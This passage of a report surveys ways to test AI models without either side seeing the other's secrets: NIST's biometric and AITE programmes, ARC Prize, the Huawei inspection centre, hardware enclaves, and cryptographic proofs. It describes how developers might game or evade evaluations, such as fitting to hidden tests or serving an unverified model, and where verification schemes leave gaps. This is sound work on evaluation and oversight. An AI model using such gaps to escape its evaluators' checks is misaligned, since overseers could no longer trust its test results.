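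Fixed outputs can also include more than a single score. Zhang and colleagues compared four programs that predict whether a student will answer the next problem correctly, using a measure on which 0.5 is no better than guessing. On a student's first attempt at a skill, the two neural networks scored about 0.63 and the two older methods between 0.48 and 0.50. By the third attempt, the scores were 0.72 and 0.69. This breakdown shows where the neural networks' advantage comes from without revealing any student's answers. A model test could report results by topic or question format in the same way if the researcher knows in advance which breakdown to request. But explaining an unexpected failure usually requires reading the model's replies.

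OpenSAFELY deals with unexpected results by letting researchers see their output before release and having trained people check it. Doing this with a secret test would create a problem that OpenSAFELY does not have, because the model's replies may repeat or give away the questions. The test owner would therefore have to trust everyone who reads them.

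## Testing programmes in which one body holds both the product and the test

Companies let outsiders run secret products on secret test material well before anyone wanted to do this with large language models. The clearest example is face recognition, where the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested developers' software since 2017 on photographs the developers never see. NIST holds both the software and the photographs.

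NIST's October 2026 results for its test of whether two photographs show the same person cover 451 developers, according to *FRTE 1:1 Verification*, a page by Neurotechnology, one of the participants. Totals for all software ever submitted are less certain. Neurotechnology counted 728 algorithms from 267 developers by March 2023, while Biometric Update's *What is the FRVT* gives 814 from 296. Any organisation in the world may enter, and NIST's *Concept, Evaluation Plan and API* states that there is no charge.

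### How NIST tests face recognition software

Developers write their software to fit an interface that NIST publishes. The interface defines the functions that NIST's program will call. One function turns a photograph into a "template", a set of numbers representing the face, and another compares two templates and returns a similarity score. The developer compiles the readable code into machine instructions, then encrypts the compiled software, signs it and sends it to NIST.

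NIST first runs the software on a few sample images that the developer has already processed, and checks that the two sets of outputs are identical. If they are not, NIST emails the differences to the developer, who can fix the software or ask NIST to continue anyway. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) explain in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* that this step only checks that the software works the same way in both places. The sample images need not resemble the test images, so they are little use for practice. NIST then measures the software's speed, runs the full test and publishes a report. If the software crashes, NIST sends the developer whatever diagnostic information it has, which is more help than MORF's users got.

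The software may use only the computer's main memory unless the interface allows something else. If the software tries to contact a server or open a file, NIST stops all of that organisation's tests and deletes its reports.

The photographs include mugshots, visa application photos and pictures taken at border crossings. The 2019 rules also mention images of child exploitation, which police need to search but developers in most countries may not legally possess. The testing body cannot give those images even to developers it trusts, so developers have to send it their software. Test owners with hazardous questions about weapons or cyberattacks face a similar constraint.

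Because NIST holds everyone's software, it can also investigate questions that a company might prefer not to raise about its own product. In 2019 NIST used more than 18 million photographs to measure how the error rates of nearly 200 algorithms from nearly 100 developers differed between demographic groups.

### Why the scores are hard to manipulate

A developer may submit new software only once every four months. Grother and colleagues say the limit is meant to slow down developers who try to tune their software to the test images, and to save computing time. NIST still applies the limit to most of its face tests.

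The agreement that developers sign also makes it hard to hide a bad result. NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) does not allow anonymous entries, and NIST publishes all results under the organisation's name. A developer can withdraw without a record only until NIST receives the software. Developers therefore cannot test many versions in private and publish only the best, as some could on Chatbot Arena. They can still make a poor score less visible, because the main results page lists only each developer's two latest algorithms and older reports go into an archive.

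Scores have improved greatly under these rules. *State of the Art in Biometrics*, by Grother, Ngan and Watson, reports results for Rank One Computing, a Denver company. In 2017 its software failed to match 28% of pairs that showed the same person, when set to accept only one in a million pairs that showed different people. By 2023 it missed fewer than 0.2%. The company could have seen its results at most a couple of dozen times in those six years, and the mugshots alone show over a million people, so tuning to the test probably doesn't explain most of the improvement.

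### Why developers hand over their software, and what NIST cannot check

Face recognition software contains valuable trade secrets, but developers usually sell it by giving customers a copy. Grother and colleagues note that it is almost always "shipped and used" without further training. Sending one more copy to a government agency adds little risk, and a good score helps sell the product.

The legal protection for developers is modest. NIST promises to take at least reasonable care of the software, not to pass it to anyone else without permission, and to use it only for the agreed test or to correct errors in earlier tests. In return, the developer promises not to bring any claim related to the test against the US government or its staff. A company that sells thousands of copies of its software might reasonably sign this, but one that has never let its weights leave its control probably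 would not.

NIST also cannot be sure that it tests what customers buy. The agreement allows developers to submit software that is not on sale or in use anywhere, so a developer could submit a slow, accurate prototype and sell a faster product. By late 2024 NIST was preparing a report on the gap between tested prototypes and deployed products, according to Biometric Update's *Iris biometric verification, palm prints tests and cheat sheets coming from NIST*.

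NIST's fingerprint tests offer a partial remedy. NIST's *FRIFTE E1N Report Card nec+0003* (2026), which covers software from the Japanese company NEC, gives a checksum for the main file, which is a short code calculated from the file's contents that almost always changes if the file changes. A customer could calculate the checksum of their own copy and compare the two. The method NIST uses, MD5, catches accidental differences but is old enough that a dishonest developer could prepare two different files with the same checksum. The report card also states that NIST did not verify the information NEC supplied about itself.

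Relying on a single custodian has caused delays. NIST closed its face tests to new software in March 2020 because of the pandemic (NIST, 2020). In 2025 the tests stopped again for over a month during a computer upgrade, according to Biometric Update's *Daon, Pixel in image quality pole positions as paused NIST biometric tests*. NIST also depends on others for photographs. It would like to test software on selfies and scans of driving licences but does not have suitable data.

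The larger limitation for outside researchers is that only NIST chooses the analyses. A university can submit its own face recognition software, but it cannot send in code to study why someone else's software fails.

### NIST's new programme for AI models

In July 2026 NIST launched AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a programme that gives outsiders a larger role. It invites data providers to submit a private dataset with a task, and model providers to submit AI models. NIST tests the models on the data and publishes the scores. A hospital with confidential scans, for example, could find out how well the leading models read them without giving the scans to any AI company. This is the simpler case, in which the researcher owns the test.

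The plan that NIST (2026) published on 24 July does not specify whether closed models will arrive as weights, in containers or through the developer's interface. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* says only that a model must be able to "adhere to the API", a set of rules for sending requests and receiving answers. A model could do that on NIST's computers or on its developer's servers. If it ran on NIST's computers, NIST would have to guard the weights. If it ran on the developer's servers, the test data would leave NIST's computers every time NIST tested a closed model, and data providers would again depend on the developer's promise not to keep the data.

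NIST's earlier programme for language models took the second route or something close to it. Under the *ARIA Data Transfer Agreement Reference*, developers gave NIST access to a chat application. NIST describes the new programme's environment as "sequestered", which suggests that it intends to keep more of the process in-house. It will treat both data and models as "controlled unclassified information", a US government category for sensitive but unclassified material. That may satisfy many data providers, but it seems like weak protection for a leading model's weights.

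The programme has not yet had to settle the matter in public. NIST's *AITE Test Results* listed no outside developer's model in August 2026. The only entry was "Example Model 1", which NIST's *AITE Overview* describes as an open-source model from autumn 2025.

| Test | What the model must do | Trials | Score of the example model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots | Estimate whether a measurement image shows one dot, two or none | 641 | 0.27 |
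| Genome variants | Decide whether every listed variant in an image of DNA data is correct | 10,000 | 0.56 |
| Public safety | Decide whether three video frames show an emergency | 3,000 | 0.07 |

Lower scores are better, but each test uses a different measure, so the rows are not comparable. The genome score is odd. The specification that NIST (2026) published for that test defines the score as the average of two error rates,

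$$C = \frac{P_{\text{miss}} + P_{\text{false alarm}}}{2},$$

where a miss means calling a faulty list correct and a false alarm means calling a correct list faulty. A program that gave the same answer every time would make one of these errors always and the other never, and so score 0.5. The example model scored 0.56, with a margin of error of about 0.01, so it did worse than a program that ignored the images. Perhaps it misread them in some systematic way, or perhaps a fault in the setup reversed some answers. NIST's staff can read the replies and find out, but the published score alone cannot settle it.

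Under the plan, NIST expects to have hundreds of tests eventually and a fully automated process. For now it will accept only a very limited number of models and tests, and it will choose data providers partly by how easy their tests are to add. It will test models in the order they are submitted, "as capacity allows". The plan sets no interval between submissions and does not specify who will pay for the computing, which could matter a lot for large models.

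### ARC Prize's two levels of secrecy

ARC Prize avoids asking developers of closed models for their weights. Its annual competition runs on Kaggle, a Google-owned website for machine learning contests. Entrants submit a program with any weights it needs, Kaggle runs it offline on the fully private puzzles, and the entrant receives a score. ARC Prize tests closed models only on the "semi-private" puzzles.

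The competition protects the questions well, but it does little for a company with a secret model, because entrants must publish their code to win a prize. It also excludes large models, since each entry in 2025 had to finish within 12 hours on a machine with four modest graphics chips, supplied by Kaggle. These rules keep the most capable commercial models out of the test with the strongest protection. The competition drew 1,455 teams and 15,154 entries, and the best entry solved 24% of the private puzzles.

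Frequent entries can also reveal information about a hidden test. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *ARC Prize 2024* that four competitions had used the same 100 private puzzles and that entrants had received roughly 10,000 scores on them. No one saw a puzzle, but each score showed whether the latest change to a program had helped, so entrants could gradually fit their programs to the puzzles by keeping the changes that raised the score. NIST limits this by accepting software only every four months, which would be far too slow for a competition that lasts less than a year. ARC Prize instead replaced the puzzles when it introduced ARC-AGI-2 in 2025.

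### The Huawei centre and the code it could not match

A British programme had more trouble establishing what it was testing. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre opened in Banbury in 2010. The government worried that flaws or deliberate back doors in the Chinese company's equipment could endanger Britain's telephone networks. Huawei owned and funded the centre, and gave its staff access to source code, the form of software that programmers write and read. The staff held British security clearances.

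A parliamentary committee objected in 2013 that Huawei was in effect paying its own inspectors. In response, the government created an Oversight Board led by a senior official of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Auditors from Ernst & Young checked each year whether the centre could work independently of Huawei's headquarters, and reported no major concerns.

The inspectors do not seem to have been lenient with the company. The Oversight Board's 2019 report describes several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues that the centre had passed on to British network operators. In the software for one mobile base station, the inspectors found 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four versions. When someone discovers a flaw in such a library, the manufacturer has to find and update every copy. The Board blamed poor engineering, and Britain's cybersecurity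 agency did not believe the Chinese state had planted the defects.

The public reports gave the overall findings without enough detail to help an attacker. The centre sent the specifics to Huawei, the government and the network operators.

The centre could not show that the source code it read was the code in use. Telephone equipment runs compiled software, so the natural check is to compile the source code again and see whether the result is identical to the file on the equipment. If it is, the source code is genuine. But compiling the same code twice often produces different files, because the tools may insert the date or a folder name, and different versions of a tool may produce different instructions. Engineers can remove these differences by carefully controlling the process, but Huawei had not done so. Some of its tools were out of date, and it kept poor records of which components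 went into which version. When two files differed, the inspectors could not easily tell whether the difference was a harmless date or a changed instruction.

Partly for this reason, the Oversight Board said in 2018 it could give only limited assurance about the risks to national security, and it repeated the warning in 2019. Work on particular products had not produced a method that covered everything in British networks. In July 2020 the government banned new purchases of Huawei's 5G equipment and gave operators until the end of 2027 to remove what they had. The immediate cause was American sanctions that cut Huawei off from its usual chip suppliers. The inspectors' access to the source code had not given the government enough confidence to keep the equipment.

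Matching AI weights should be easier, because nobody compiles them. A custodian could calculate a checksum for the weights it tested, and someone with access to the developer's servers could compare it with the checksum of the copy there. The checksums can still differ for innocent reasons, because developers often store weights with less precise numbers to save memory or rearrange them for a different type of chip. The custodian and developer would need to agree in advance on which version counts. Even then, a match would not show whether the public service adds filters or other models around the weights.

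### Why frontier weights are a harder case

NIST's submission rules would transfer easily to AI models because they don't depend on the size of the model or the value of its weights. A custodian could limit how often a developer submits, publish every result by name and compare a few sample outputs with the developer's own.

Frontier AI models need much more powerful hardware than the biometric programs NIST tests. The face recognition programs that Grother and colleagues compare use between 148 megabytes and 5.6 gigabytes of memory, and NEC's main fingerprint file takes up 370 megabytes. NIST times its iris recognition tests on ordinary Intel server processors. Developers of closed models rarely disclose their size, but some open models have about a trillion weights. At one byte per weight, that is a terabyte, about 180 times the memory of the largest face recognition program in the comparison.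 Running such a model at a useful speed takes at least a server full of specialised AI chips. NIST can offer free tests to hundreds of face recognition developers because each test is fairly cheap. A custodian for frontier models would need a much larger budget or would have to charge fees.

The theft of a frontier model's weights would do far more lasting damage than the theft of a face recognition program from NIST, which the developer already distributes and would soon replace with a new version. NIST's long record shows that competitors will trust a neutral agency with software they already ship, but not that the agency's computers would withstand an intelligence service trying to steal something far more valuable. An agency that tested frontier models this way would hold both the weights and the test questions, so a single break-in could expose both.

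## How hardware and cryptography reduce the trust placed in a custodian

NIST's staff can read both the software and the photographs they hold, which is acceptable for products that developers already sell. A custodian of frontier weights would be safer if it could run a test without being able to read the weights or the test data. Hardware enclaves could make this possible. Some cryptographic methods offer similar protection without special chips but are much slower.

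### What each side hides, and from whom

The mutual privacy problem extends beyond weights and questions to how developers design and train their models. Developers keep these methods secret because a competitor could copy a good idea without stealing the model itself. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Evaluators want some of this information because it helps them explain a model's behaviour. They may also want a version without safety training, to find out what the model could do if someone got around its safeguards.

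Test owners hide their questions and sometimes their scoring methods. If a developer knew that an evaluator would count only how many harmful messages a filter caught, it could make the filter flag almost everything. Bucknall and colleagues compare this kind of cheating to the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company's cars detected the official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel and weakened their emission controls the rest of the time. An AI developer usually knows when outsiders are testing its model, so it would not need to detect the test.

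Some of these needs conflict. A developer wants to be sure evaluators stay within agreed rules, especially when they are trying to get dangerous answers out of a model. The obvious way to check is to read their requests, but that would reveal the test questions, which the evaluators want to keep private.

A custodian with access to everything could reassure both sides, though Bucknall and colleagues expect developers to be reluctant to give up control. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024) are more pessimistic, arguing in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* that an auditor needs rare expertise and strong security, and that in many cases there is no third party that both sides trust.

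### The Millionaires' Problem

In a classic puzzle, two millionaires want to know which of them is richer without telling each other how much they have. If their fortunes are $a$ and $b$, they want to calculate

$$f(a,b) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a > b \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and learn nothing about each other's fortune except what follows from the answer. They could both confide in a friend, who would then be a custodian. Trask and colleagues explain how an enclave can replace the friend. One millionaire starts an enclave with a short open-source program that accepts two numbers, announces which is larger, deletes everything and shuts down. Both check that the enclave is running exactly this program, and only then send their numbers. In a double-blind evaluation, $a$ is the weights, $b$ is the test set and $f$ is the score.

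This protection is limited because repeated outputs can reveal a secret input. In the puzzle, a millionaire who could repeat the comparison with made-up numbers could halve the range of possible answers each time, and so find the other's exact fortune among a million possibilities in twenty comparisons. The parties therefore also have to agree on what the program may output and how often it may run.

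### How an enclave shows what it is running

An enclave's chip uses secret numbers burned into it at the factory to derive a private key for signing messages and a matching public key for checking the signatures. The manufacturer publishes certificates for the public keys, so anyone can confirm that a signature came from a genuine chip.

A separate, temporary key encrypts the enclave's memory, and the chip destroys that key when the enclave stops. Software inside the enclave also encrypts whatever it saves to disk. A cloud company employee who inspected the memory or the disk should find only scrambled data, although researchers have found ways to break such protection.

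Encryption does not protect the data if the software inside the enclave leaks it. An administrator might log in remotely and change the program after everyone has checked it. The enclave therefore runs a stripped-down operating system with no remote login, keyboard, mouse or screen, and its programs can send out little or no data.

The parties need evidence that the enclave is running this software. As the enclave starts, each layer of software calculates a hash of the next layer before handing over control. A hash is a checksum designed so that nobody can feasibly prepare two files with the same one. The layers run from the firmware, the basic software that starts the machine, through the operating system to the program that runs the test. The chip then signs a report of all these hashes.

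The report must be recent and come from the right machine. Each party sends the enclave a random number to include in the report, so a dishonest operator cannot reuse one from before someone changed the software. The enclave also creates a new pair of keys when it starts and puts the public key in the report. The parties use that key to set up an encrypted connection. Otherwise, the operator could show them a genuine report from one machine and send their data to another.

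A hash can show that the software is a particular file, but not what the file does. The remedy is a reproducible build, which Huawei's inspectors lacked. The programmers publish source code that anyone can compile into an identical file with the same hash. A party can compile the code itself or rely on someone it trusts to do so. One honest person who gets a different hash and publishes it is enough to expose a substitution.

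Before sending anything secret, each party checks that the signature traces back to the manufacturer, that the report contains its random number, and that every hash matches the software it expects. Neither party has to rely on the other or on a custodian to confirm this.

### What both sides must still trust

Both sides still have to trust the chip's manufacturer. If the secret numbers leaked, or the manufacturer mishandled the keys behind its certificates, someone could fake a report. The manufacturer also keeps its lowest-level firmware secret, so outsiders cannot rebuild it. Trask and colleagues point out some limits on this risk. The key that signs the report depends on the firmware's version, so a machine cannot pass off old firmware as new, and a party can reject versions with known flaws. Every customer also gets the same firmware, so a cloud company could not target one victim with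 a special version.

Most customers can reasonably trust that the chip manufacturer and the cloud company will not conspire against them, because both would lose a lot of business if caught. That assumption is less safe if a government wants the weights or the test questions. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA, which make the chips these enclaves use, are all American, as are the largest cloud companies, so a foreign test owner might worry that one government could pressure them all. The assumption is also weaker when the developer owns the cloud, as Google did in its 2026 pilot.

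Software can contain mistakes even when its hashes match, and a flaw in any layer could expose the data. Song (2026) adds in *FlashProve-Next* that this kind of attestation works only on certain chips, which do not include Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. A developer that normally uses TPUs or Trainium would have to adapt its model for the test, and the adapted version might behave slightly differently from the public one.

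### When the code is secret too

The two millionaires could both read the program before using it. A model test is harder because each side also brings code it may not want to show. The developer's code for running the model can contain trade secrets, and the evaluator's grading code can reveal what counts as a correct answer. If the test owner cannot read the developer's code, it cannot tell whether that code will save the questions and send them to the developer. Attestation would only confirm that the enclave ran that code, not show what the code does.

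Trask and colleagues' solution is for the developer to black out the sensitive parts of its code and let the enclave check that those parts call only functions on an approved list. This works because developers build models with open-source libraries such as PyTorch, which supply functions for adding and multiplying large tables of numbers. Only the way the developer combines these functions is secret. The approved list includes functions that do calculations, such as adding two tables, and leaves out any that could send data out of the enclave or save it where it might leak. The evaluator can hide parts of its grading code in the same way.

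The check shows that hidden code cannot contact the outside world, but not that the code does its job properly. Hidden grading code made entirely of approved functions could still mark answers unfairly, and hidden code on the developer's side could give the model help that the public version does not get. Secrets could also leak through the permitted results. For example, if the evaluator's hidden code could read the weights, it might encode pieces of them in the last decimals of a score. The parties can reduce this risk by limiting which data each piece of code can read and by rounding the scores.

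The method also requires the developer to build the hidden parts from functions that the other side can inspect. Commercial models often run on the developer's own optimised code, and Google did not manage to remove all of it for its pilot.

### The double-blind protocol from launch to result

The full procedure uses PySyft, open-source software from the nonprofit OpenMined, to manage submissions and approvals inside the enclave.

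1. The developer gathers the weights and the code for running the model, while the evaluator gathers the questions and the grading code. They confirm that they want to work together.
2. One of them starts the enclave, usually on a rented cloud machine, and pays for it. This party can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
3. Each party asks the enclave for its signed report and checks it.
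4. If the two sets of code have to fit together closely, each party can upload a mock version of its model or test for the other to practise on. For simple questions and answers, a description of the interface is enough.
5. Each party uploads its real material and its code, with any secret parts of the code blacked out.
6. Each party reviews the other's code, along with the enclave's confirmation that the hidden parts use only approved functions. It then tells the enclave whether it approves.
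7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and sends the result to one or both of them, as they have agreed. Then it shuts down.

The parties upload their secrets before they approve each other's code. This is safe only because both have already checked that the enclave is running the real PySyft, which will not run anything without both approvals.

If everything works as designed, the enclave's host needs to be trusted much less than NIST does. The host cannot read the weights or the questions, so even one of the two parties can host it. The host can still interrupt a test, and a developer hosting the enclave might do so if it expected a poor score. A neutral host that published a list of every test it started would make interruptions harder to hide.

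The protocol covers the easier case, in which the evaluator owns the test. An earlier version is closer to MORF. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes a 2024 pilot designed so that a researcher could propose an evaluation without seeing either the model or the test set. The researcher writes code using mock versions of both and submits it with policies on the inputs, how the code runs and the outputs. The owners of the model and the test set then read the code and decide whether to approve it. A log lets them review every action in the project.

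These policies apply structured transparency, an idea Trask and others set out in a 2020 paper, *Beyond privacy trade-offs with structured transparency*. The parties specify which calculation may use the data and who may see the result, instead of choosing between sharing the data and keeping it secret. The 2026 protocol takes two requirements from the same paper. Privacy means that the computer's operator cannot see the data, and veracity means that the operator cannot secretly run something else and return a false result.

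This version could suit the university group that wants to reword a private benchmark's instructions. The group's code would not need to be secret, so both owners could read all of it and would not need the approved list. But they would have to read it carefully each time the group changed it. The 2024 version also showed the researcher the model's architecture, which a developer of closed models would probably not accept.

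### Three cryptographic alternatives

Cryptography can provide some of the same guarantees without special chips. Secure multiparty computation splits private data among several computers so that none of them can read it. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate on data that it cannot decrypt. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation is correct without revealing the private data it used.

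The table gives one of the largest tests of each method. A token is the word or piece of a word that a language model reads or writes in one step. Each row's figures are for a different number of tokens. The first row comes from *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026), which reviewed 62 systems. The second comes from *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026), and the third from a comparison in *Sable* (Solberg, 2026).

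| Method and system | What it guarantees | What it leaves exposed | Size of model | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiparty computation (SIGMA, 2024) | Neither side sees the other's secret | The length of the text; possible use of the wrong model | 13 billion weights | 38 seconds and 19 GB of messages per token, plus 419 GB of keys prepared in advance |
| Homomorphic encryption (TurboFHE, 2026) | The developer cannot read the questions | Possible use of the wrong model | 8 billion weights | 21.6 seconds to read 128 tokens on eight graphics chips |
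| Zero-knowledge proof (FlashProve, 2026) | The stated model gave the answer, and its weights stay secret | The questions, which the developer can read | 401 billion weights, 16 billion of them in use for each token | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens on one graphics chip |

### Calculating on secrets

Multiparty computation solves the Millionaires' Problem without an enclave. One millionaire might split the number 7 into 3,921 and −3,914 and give each part to a different computer. If the parts are random enough, neither part alone reveals anything about the 7. To add two secret numbers, each computer adds the parts it holds. To multiply them, the computers need random numbers prepared in advance and must exchange messages. The more complicated functions inside a language model take many rounds of messages, which makes the method slow.

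Researchers have used it to test models before. *PrivFair* (2022) presented software for checking whether a model treats groups of people fairly, without disclosing the model's parameters or the test data. This is effectively a double-blind evaluation, though it predates today's large models.

Most of the systems that Das and colleagues reviewed protect both sides' secrets, but 55 of the 62 assume that everyone follows the procedure honestly. A developer with a financial stake in the score has a reason not to. Even a system that catches cheating during the calculation cannot stop a developer from supplying the wrong weights at the start. SIGMA also needs a custodian of its own, a separate dealer who prepares its keys and who could expose one side's secret by helping the other. Only seven of the 62 systems run the original model exactly. The rest approximate or modify it to save time, which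 could change the score.

Since SIGMA's test in 2024, no system with full protection has run a larger model that uses all its weights for every token. One such system, CryptoMoE, has run a model with 16.4 billion weights, but that model uses only about 2.8 billion of them for each token. Das and colleagues estimate that a model with 70 billion weights would take about 115 seconds per token, not counting the time to prepare the keys. At that speed, generating 500-token answers to 1,000 questions would take almost two years.

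Homomorphic encryption suits the easier case well. The evaluator encrypts the questions, the developer runs the model on the encrypted text, and the evaluator decrypts the answers. The weights never leave the developer's computers and the developer cannot read the questions, so neither side needs a custodian. But the evaluator cannot check which model produced the answers, and the developer cannot monitor the requests for misuse.

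The method is slow because the computer can do little with encrypted numbers except add and multiply them, so it has to approximate everything else. Each multiplication also reduces how many more calculations the computer can do before it has to run a slow step called bootstrapping, which restores that capacity. TurboFHE's 21.6 seconds covers only reading a prompt about as long as a short paragraph, after which the model still has to write its answer one token at a time.

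### Proving which model answered

Zero-knowledge proofs can help an evaluator confirm which model it is testing. The developer first publishes a commitment, which is a code calculated from the model's weights. The code does not reveal the weights, and the developer cannot later match it to different ones. The developer can then attach a proof to each answer showing that it came from those weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that this lets customers check that a response came from the model the developer named and not from a cheaper substitute.

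In 2024, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues applied the idea to entire audits with ZkAudit. The developer commits to its training data and weights, and proves that training on the data produced the weights. An auditor then sends a function to compute, such as a check for copyrighted material, and gets back the result with a proof. Audits cost as little as $10 for a recommender system and $108 for an image classifier. Both models were small, and ZkAudit revealed their architecture. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) has since extended proofs about training to a language model with 1.1 billion weights.

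Bucknall and colleagues object that ZkAudit assumes the developer can see the whole audit. The proof prevents the developer from lying about the result, but the developer has to run the auditor's function, so it can read any test questions the function contains.

Proofs of single answers have become much faster. An earlier system, zkLLM, took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights, according to *DiFR* (2025). Anthropic's FlashProve can now do this for a far larger model in seconds, although Song notes that proving still takes 71 to 93 times as long as the model normally takes to read the text. By default, FlashProve checks only one token, the model's top choice after up to about a thousand tokens of text, which is enough for a single-letter multiple-choice answer. For longer answers, an optional setting checks every token by a looser standard.

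FlashProve proves statements about a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary computer arithmetic can round differently from one run to the next. Solberg's system, Sable, also uses a whole-number version, and it proved 4,096 tokens of a model with 32 billion weights in 92.5 seconds. Sable's whole-number version predicted the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. On two other models, its benchmark scores were within 1.7 points of the originals. Differences this small may not matter for most tests, but the proof applies to customers' answers only if the developer serves them the whole-number version. Sable's proofs also leak information about the weights, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 of them would reveal the weights completely. A developer that produced one proof per question would pass that number during its fourth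 run of the 5,000 problems in MATH.

Other systems reduce the work by checking only random samples of the calculations. One of them, Song's FlashProve-Next, also works on the original model instead of a whole-number version. At its default settings, it can accept an answer even if almost half the tokens break the agreed rules for choosing them. This may be enough to catch a company that serves a cheaper model, but changing one token can turn a wrong test answer into a right one. Lowering the limit from a half to a tenth makes a proof take about 6.6 times as much work. The main published timing, 450 seconds, is for a model with only 0.6 billion weights. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) tried sampled proofs on a model with 70 billion weights, but only in a single run.

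Zero-knowledge proofs may be most useful when combined with an enclave. An enclave can keep the test questions secret from the developer, but it cannot show that the model it tested is the one customers use. If the enclave also calculated a commitment from the tested weights, the developer could later attach proofs to its public answers, and customers could check them against that commitment. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that cryptography might eventually provide this kind of link between the tested model and the public one.

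A test owner cannot set up these protections alone. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examined 50 defences for AI services and found that customers needed the provider's cooperation to adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against it. Developers will therefore do the extra work only if they want an independent score enough, or if a law or a large customer requires it.

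## Pilot evaluations of language models in hardware enclaves, 2024 to 2026

In the summer of 2026, Google let outsiders test one of its secret models inside a hardware enclave, using questions that were also secret. Earlier trials of the method mostly used public models or public tests, so nobody stood to lose much if the protection failed. Those trials still show how much work the procedure takes and what a researcher can learn from it.

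### A rehearsal with GPT-2

OpenMined ran a first trial in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an open model from 2019, in place of its closed models, and AISI supplied five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, in place of its confidential tests. The enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud and combined an AMD processor with an NVIDIA H100, the first graphics chip to support hardware enclaves.

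A researcher wrote the code for the test using mock versions of the model and the test data, and the two organisations approved the code before the enclave ran it on the real files. Trask and colleagues reported that the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a single call. Transferring the files, running the model and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, or about 4%. People spent the rest writing the code and agreeing on it. The partners published no score, which would have meant little because the test had only five questions.

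A real evaluation would probably take much longer to approve, because both assets in this trial were already public and nobody had to read the code suspiciously. The 28 minutes also exclude the time before the call. Trask and colleagues planned to judge the method partly by how long each organisation took to get internal approval for the trial, but published no figure for this. Each organisation also had to let the other's server through its firewall, which a company with valuable weights might not agree to quickly.

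### Searching training data without reading it

OpenMined's software, PySyft, can also give outsiders limited access to a model's training data. EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open language models, worked with OpenMined to let an evaluator search a non-public training set for information about biological agents. Most of the set's over 200,000 documents were ordinary web text, but AISI had contributed a private collection with a lot of material on the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, the influenza virus and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV). The partners chose these microbes as fairly harmless substitutes for more dangerous pathogens.

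The evaluator practised on mock documents and then submitted code, which EleutherAI reviewed and ran. The code used TF-IDF, a standard search method that ranks a document higher the more often it uses search terms that are rare in the other documents. EleutherAI inspected the roughly 60 documents the search flagged and gave the evaluator only a summary.

| Search term | Share of flagged documents that were relevant | Share of relevant documents found |
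|---|---|---|
| "subtilis" | 79% | 79% |
| "influenza" | 21% | 57% |
| "RSV" | 11% | 60% |

The search worked best for "subtilis", probably because people write that name in fewer ways. Almost nine in ten of the documents it flagged for RSV were false alarms. EleutherAI read documents the search had missed and found that many were about laboratory products and reagents. An evaluator who receives only a summary cannot read the documents, so EleutherAI suggests that a developer might sometimes release a small sample to help explain the errors.

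The partners could calculate these percentages because they already knew which documents were relevant. An evaluator searching a real company's training data would not know this, so a search that found nothing might simply have missed the relevant documents. EleutherAI advises measuring the method's accuracy on other data first.

The evaluator also had to trust EleutherAI to run the approved code on the promised documents. EleutherAI's account mentions no hardware enclave and lists proof of an honest run as a feature still to be developed. This makes the project more like MORF than a double-blind evaluation, but MORF's universities had no obvious reason to hide what was in their records, whereas an AI company might if its training data contained something embarrassing.

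MedPerf, a platform from the AI benchmarking organisation MLCommons, uses a similar arrangement for medical models. It sends the models to the institutions that hold patients' data, so the data never leave. Trask and colleagues (2026) report that MedPerf has more recently tested encrypted medical imaging models inside Confidential Space, Google Cloud's enclave service. This kind of encryption could let a company test its model on a hospital's data without giving the hospital a readable copy.

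### A design for examining a model's internals

Some evaluators want to see what happens inside a model as well as what it writes. Tlaie and Farrell argue in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) that this access is important for finding hidden risks. Tlaie later worked on the problem for Pour Demain, a Brussels AI policy think tank, which published a design in 2026 for giving evaluators partial access inside an enclave.

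McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, describe the design and a test of it. They write for Tinfoil, the company whose enclave service Pour Demain used. An evaluator could do four things without being able to take the weights away:

- record activations, the numbers that each layer of the model produces while it processes text;
- change those numbers and see how the model's answers change;
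- see which "experts" the model uses for each token, if it is a model that activates only some of its parts at a time;
- measure how sensitive the model's output is to each part of the input.

Software at the enclave's exit restricts and monitors what the evaluator can export. The 2026 paper *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a similar combination of an enclave, a standard interface for examining the model and a controlled exit.

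Pour Demain tried the approach on GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion weights, using eight NVIDIA H200 chips. It recorded the activations with vllm-lens, a free tool from AISI. Turning on the enclave's protection made the model about 33% slower and another model in the same test 38% slower.

Most of this slowdown comes from how vllm-lens works. To produce one token, the main processor has to send the graphics chip hundreds of instructions. Fast software records the whole sequence once and replays it with a single command. The recording leaves out the small programs that vllm-lens uses to copy the activations, so the tool turns replay off and the processor sends every instruction separately. This is slow on any computer and even slower in an enclave, where traffic between the two chips is encrypted.

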